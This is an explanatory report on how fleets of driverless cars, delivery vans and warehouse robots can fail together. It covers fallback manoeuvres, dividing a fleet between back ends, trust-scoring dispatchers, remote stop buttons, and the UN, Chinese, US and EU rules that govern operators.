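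Pulling over is better, and regulators increasingly expect it. Sun Hang, who helped draft China's 2026 standard for automated driving, explains the aim in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026). A Level 3 car, which still has a driver to fall back on, should stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car, which doesn't need a driver within its operating conditions, should reach a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. These are goals for a single car, and a city centre may not have enough such places for 500 cars.

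If a vehicle finishes its trip after losing its link, it doesn't have to search for somewhere to stop, and a short outage causes the least disruption. But the operator can't recall a hijacked van. An intruder could send a van to a false address and then cut its link, and the van would keep going. As a compromise, the vehicle could drive for a limited time, say ten minutes, and then go to the nearest of several stopping places stored in its memory.

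Returning to base clears the streets, but only as fast as the depot can take the cars in. If 500 cars head for one depot whose gate admits ten a minute, the last car waits up to 50 minutes. The operator therefore needs agreements with several car parks, and each car needs to have its assigned car park stored in advance.

The best response also depends on what else has failed. A car that has lost its link and whose sensors disagree about its position should stop sooner than one that has only lost its link. An attacker could use this to make cars stop sooner by cutting the link and spoofing the position together, though only for cars within range of a transmitter.

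### Keeping a fault from spreading

An operator can divide its fleet between independent back ends. Suppose 10,000 vehicles depend on one back end with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The average is 100 vehicle stoppages a year, but they all come in the rare year when everything stops. With ten independent back ends of the same reliability, the average is still 100. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises to

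$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

but each failure stops only 1,000 vehicles. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in $10^{20}$. The exchange is worth making because harm grows faster than the number of stopped vehicles. Recovery crews who can cope with 1,000 may be helpless with 10,000.

Real back ends are rarely that independent, because they may share a login, an update key or a software flaw. If each back end serves one city, a failure stops every car in that city. Splitting each city's cars evenly between two back ends would keep half of them moving if one failed, but two dispatchers would have to share the same streets and customers.

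Staggered updates limit the harm from bad software in a similar way. The operator sends a new version to 100 vehicles, waits, and then sends it to the rest. If a fault appears about once in every 1,000 vehicle-days, the chance of seeing it within $d$ days is

$$1-0.999^{100d}$$

which is about 10% after one day and 63% after ten. Waiting doesn't help with a fault that appears only in a blackout, or with malicious code that activates on a chosen date. It also leaves the other vehicles without any security fix the update contains. Operators need a faster track for urgent fixes, and an intruder with access to the update service would choose that track.

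When these measures fail, people must take over. They need a recent copy of the job list on a separate system and a way to move each vehicle without the cloud, such as a physical key kept at the depot. An operator can rehearse by disconnecting a few dozen vans on a quiet night and timing the recovery. The restart needs practice too, because vehicles that all reconnect at once can overload the assistance desk again. If 800 cars each send one request to a desk that resolves 50 a minute, the last car waits 16 minutes. Reconnecting the cars in batches avoids this.

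### Dispatchers that stop trusting a vehicle

A smaller fault may involve one vehicle reporting a false position. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with taxi demand from central San Francisco. The compromised vehicle reports a position that gets it assigned to a passenger, then never arrives. The dispatcher keeps reassigning waiting passengers, but it may assign them to the same vehicle again.

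The fleet had 35 honest vehicles, the fewest that could keep up with demand. Adding one vehicle that misreported its position made the dispatcher's cost function rise throughout two simulated days. This result is less severe than it sounds because the function includes the running total of cancelled requests, which can never fall, so even a small, steady loss of rides counts as instability. Limiting how far the reported position could be from the true one didn't remove the damage, and it made the false reports harder to detect.

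The proposed dispatcher keeps two scores for each vehicle. One comes from an independent check of its position. The other comes from its work, and its average value is

$$\text{trust}=\frac{1+0.25\,g}{2+0.25\,(g+b)}$$

where $g$ is the number of completed pickups and $b$ the number of penalties for passengers the vehicle failed to collect. A new vehicle starts at 0.5. The dispatcher removes it for good when the score falls to 0.1 and there is enough evidence behind it, or when the position check is bad enough by itself.

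A vehicle that never collects anyone needs 32 penalties before its work score reaches 0.1. One abandoned passenger can bring two penalties, so the vehicle could abandon 16 to 32 passengers before then. The position check can catch large lies about location sooner but is weaker against small ones. In a comparison, using both scores left the fewest false vehicles in service and wrongly removed few honest ones. The work score alone removed no honest vehicles but could take longer to catch false ones.

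Removing the false vehicle doesn't repair the damage already done. The researchers also tested a dispatcher that simulates the coming minutes before each decision. Without the trust scores, it could do worse than a simple dispatcher because every simulation treated the false vehicle as real. With the scores, it sometimes still failed to recover when it looked ten minutes ahead, but operation was stable when it looked 20 minutes ahead. It outperformed the simple dispatcher in a test with a 30-minute outlook and 49 honest vehicles, 40% more than the minimum. Spare vehicles may therefore matter as much as good detection.

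An attacker could evade the work score by doing some of its jobs, since a vehicle that collected one passenger in five would never fall to 0.1. Francos and colleagues leave such partly cooperative attackers to future work, along with Sybil attacks and break-ins at the monitor. Their simulation could compare each reported position with the true one, but a real operator would need a second source, such as a separate tracker. Permanent removal is also risky if someone spoofs vehicles from the roadside, because the dispatcher would remove honest ones. The researchers suggest temporary quarantine or fewer jobs instead.

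### Should anyone have a stop button?

A remote stop would let police halt a stolen driverless truck or keep a robotaxi away from a fire. The operator needs one too, in case it discovers new software is dangerous. The objection is that an extortionist would want a command that can stop every vehicle, and an intruder who gained access to it wouldn't have to find any flaw in the vehicles.

Most of the benefit of a police stop button comes from stopping single vehicles, but the main danger is that someone uses it to stop many. If police in a large city used the button 50 times a year, each time on one vehicle, a single misuse against a fleet of 10,000 would stop as many vehicles as the police would in 200 years. A button that works on only one named vehicle at a time would keep nearly all the benefit. The operator would also need to limit how often anyone can press it, so that nobody can stop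 many vehicles one by one.

What a vehicle does when told to stop matters as much as who can give the order. A false command causes far less harm if the vehicle uses its own sensors to pull over than if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway. For a whole fleet, the safer order is usually to take no new trips and leave the road, with an immediate halt reserved for faults that make driving dangerous. Signed commands and approval by two people reduce the risk of misuse, but they also slow the response, and an officer facing a runaway truck can't wait for a second approval.

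Some authorities allow more than a stop. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Chongqing's law on connected vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, provides for a safety officer to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. This source is an unofficial guide on the site NewlyPossible.org, and its compiler used language models and consulted experts in China. Unlike the Chongqing law, the industry guidance in AVSC (2023) treats remote assistance as advice only.

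AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024 with duties starting on 1 July 2026, gives emergency officials a narrower power. They can send a company a message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A forged message could clear robotaxis from a district, but it wouldn't make them stop in the road.

### What binds whom

Some of the main rules apply to the vehicle, and others to the cloud service, the operator or the warehouse robot. None of them clearly requires an operator to show in advance what hundreds of its vehicles would do if they all lost the same service.

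| Rule | Status | What it covers | Evidence about the whole fleet | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | In force since 2021 | Vehicle; maker's handling of threats, including those from the cloud | Yearly report on attacks, no stoppage test | Approval before sale |
| UN Regulation 156 (software updates) | In force since 2021 | Vehicle; maker's update process | No | Approval before sale |
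| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Adopted June 2026 | Vehicle and maker | Monitoring in service | Approval before sale |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | Engineering by makers and suppliers | No | Voluntary, or by contract |
| China's GB 44495 (cybersecurity) | In force since January 2026 | Vehicle, its connections and maker's processes | No | Ban on sale |
| China's GB 44721 (automated driving) | From 1 July 2027 | Vehicle, maker and remote assistance | No fleet test announced | Ban on sale |
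| US connected-vehicle rule | From model year 2027 | Origin of the vehicle's software and communications hardware | No | Ban on import and sale, penalties |
| California's permits | In force | Maker and operator | No general test | Suspension or loss of permit |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Warehouse robot and the cloud functions it needs | No | Fines, withdrawal from sale |
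| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Warehouse robot | No | Withdrawal from sale |
| EU NIS2 Directive | National laws due by October 2024 | Larger operators and cloud providers | Continuity plans | Audits and fines |

### The UN rules

Many countries, including those of the EU, Japan and Britain, let a maker sell a vehicle model only after an authority has approved it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of that approval. The maker has to show that it can find and manage threats throughout a vehicle's life, and the listed threats include attacks on back-end servers, false satellite messages and Sybil attacks. Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. Regulation 156 makes software updates part of approval too, and requires a vehicle to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state if an update fails. Neither regulation makes the operator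 responsible for its staff accounts, and Curry found a way into Subaru's cars through such an account.

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard that describes how engineers should build security into a vehicle, and manufacturers often use it to support their case for approval. China adopted an identical national version in October 2025, which is also voluntary.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. They start in January 2027, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as China and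 the United States, which must then write it into their own law.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a safety management system, a documented safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that outsiders also audit the maker's safety management, and that makers must monitor and report on their vehicles in service. Such reports could reveal a mass stoppage afterwards, but they can't prove beforehand that one won't happen.

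Small delivery robots may not fit these rules. *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that UN expert groups concluded these robots and urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category.

### China before and after Wuhan

China already had a trial scheme that covered operators as well as makers. Under the 2023 rules, makers and operators applied together, and a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the operator's duties include monitoring vehicles in real time, managing the staff who watch them and protecting the network. The scheme's official guide has a separate part on suspension and exit.

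After the Wuhan stoppage, regulators stopped issuing permits. The pause lasted several months, and permits were available again by 23 July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A freeze puts strong pressure on companies, but it also penalizes those whose cars never stopped, and it doesn't specify what needs fixing.

The new automated-driving standard, GB 44721, is more specific. 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft sent for approval in June required a vehicle to control itself sensibly with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than simply pass the problem to remote staff. This requirement closely matches what reportedly went wrong in Wuhan, although work on the standard had begun in 2025, according to the industry ministry's announcement. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*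 (2026) reports that the final text covers remote assistance, but the published summaries don't repeat the clause about lost communication.

A maker has to pass tests and a review of its safety records before it can sell a model, but the tests may miss a fleet-wide fault. A draft Beijing standard for closed-course trials, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, has sections on minimal-risk manoeuvres and on communication between car and cloud. A car could do well on both and still have a fault that makes it and a hundred others look for the same parking space.

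Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers seeking approval for new vehicle models in China have had to meet the cybersecurity standard GB 44495, which covers a vehicle's outside connections, updates and data. A separate standard for the cloud platforms, whose servers can each command thousands of vehicles, has been in force since October but is only a recommendation.

City rules come closer to addressing mass stoppages. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai has required operators of driverless test and demonstration vehicles to send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes since 30 October 2026. If 100 cars stop together, no crew will be free for a second car in time, so the operator needs about 100 crews. Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with special approval. At one officer for every three vehicles, a fleet of 3,000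 would need 1,000 officers. Waymo reported roughly 70 assistants for a fleet of that size, though they answer questions rather than supervise each car.

The national standard, GB 44721, may not cover driverless delivery vans. It applies to ordinary passenger and goods vehicles, while several cities regulate low-speed delivery vans separately as "functional driverless vehicles". A draft revision of the traffic law, published in August 2026, would require ministries to write national rules for these vans and let authorities suspend an automated-driving system that endangers road safety. Under another planned standard, vehicles and company platforms would report safety events to a national platform, where officials might see patterns across reports.

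### The United States and California

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans certain communications and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia from model year 2027, and communications hardware with such links from model year 2030. This addresses concerns like Norway's about its Chinese buses, but not security failures such as an American company leaving a default password on its server. The rule also excludes vehicles over about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so it doesn't apply to heavy driverless trucks like Aurora's.

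California regulates the companies more directly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and its utilities commission issues permits for carrying passengers. Since 2018, deployment rules have required makers to certify that their vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false commands. The regulators' main power is to revoke permits. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that regulators took away Cruise's permit after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and that Cruise eventually closed its service. AB 1777, a milder measure, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

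### Europe's rules for robots and operators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software, but not road vehicles that already need approval under the vehicle rules. It therefore applies to warehouse robots and to any cloud service they need to work. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, a flaw like the missing ownership check on Pudu's servers could put a maker in breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

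The Machinery Regulation, which deals with physical safety, requires makers to protect a robot's safety controls against deliberate tampering. The default password on older MiR robots did not provide that protection. Where a mobile machine needs a supervisor, that person must also be able to stop it, restart it or move it to safety remotely, but only while able to see the area, directly or by camera. That condition is practical in a warehouse but would be hard to meet for a van fleet spread across a city.

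NIS2 is the European rule that comes closest to covering the operator's own computers. It applies to larger courier firms, vehicle makers, cloud providers and operators of intelligent transport systems, but an ordinary haulage company may fall outside it. Covered firms must have plans for keeping their services running and must report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A courier firm could meet the planning requirement with a plan that covers restoring its servers but not dealing with vans stopped in the road.

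### Objections from makers and researchers

Makers have complained that each country's separate rules add cost and uncertainty. The UN texts partly address this, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. But a common rule for approving vehicles doesn't replace local rules for operating them, such as Shanghai's 15-minute limit, which depends on the city's traffic. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

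Security specialists often object that rules such as Regulation 155 check a company's procedures more than its results, so a maker with an approved process can still ship a serious flaw. The reply is that no test can include attacks nobody has thought of, so authorities need to know that the maker will detect them and fix the flaws they exploit. That argument is persuasive for new kinds of attack but weaker for mass stoppages, which are a known problem that operators can rehearse handling.

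Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two American specialists in automated vehicles, told Reuters in an article carried by Insurance Journal that once fleets pass a certain size, extra permit conditions should require operators to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Waymo responded to the blackout by refining its confirmation checks and sending its whole fleet an update with information about power cuts. These changes may well prevent a repeat of that evening, but they address only one cause of failure. An attack on the assistance desk, or an earthquake that also took down the mobile network, would test other parts of the system.

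A fleet-size threshold has its own weakness, because 50 cars at busy junctions can do more harm than 500 in the suburbs. A regulator could instead require a result, such as clearing 90% of vehicles from traffic lanes within 20 minutes of losing the back end, and watch the operator test this with part of its fleet.

Companies' reporting duties are also disputed. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft UN rules required a company to report a vehicle that failed to reach its safe stopped state when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, a term the draft didn't define (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the note). On that reading, a car that halted in the fast lane of an elevated road would count as having stopped successfully, though a resulting crash might need its own report. The forum changed some fallback provisions before adopting the rules in June,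 so the gap may be smaller now. In November 2026, governments including China, the EU and the United States proposed further work on the rules, with the last draft amendments due by January 2029.
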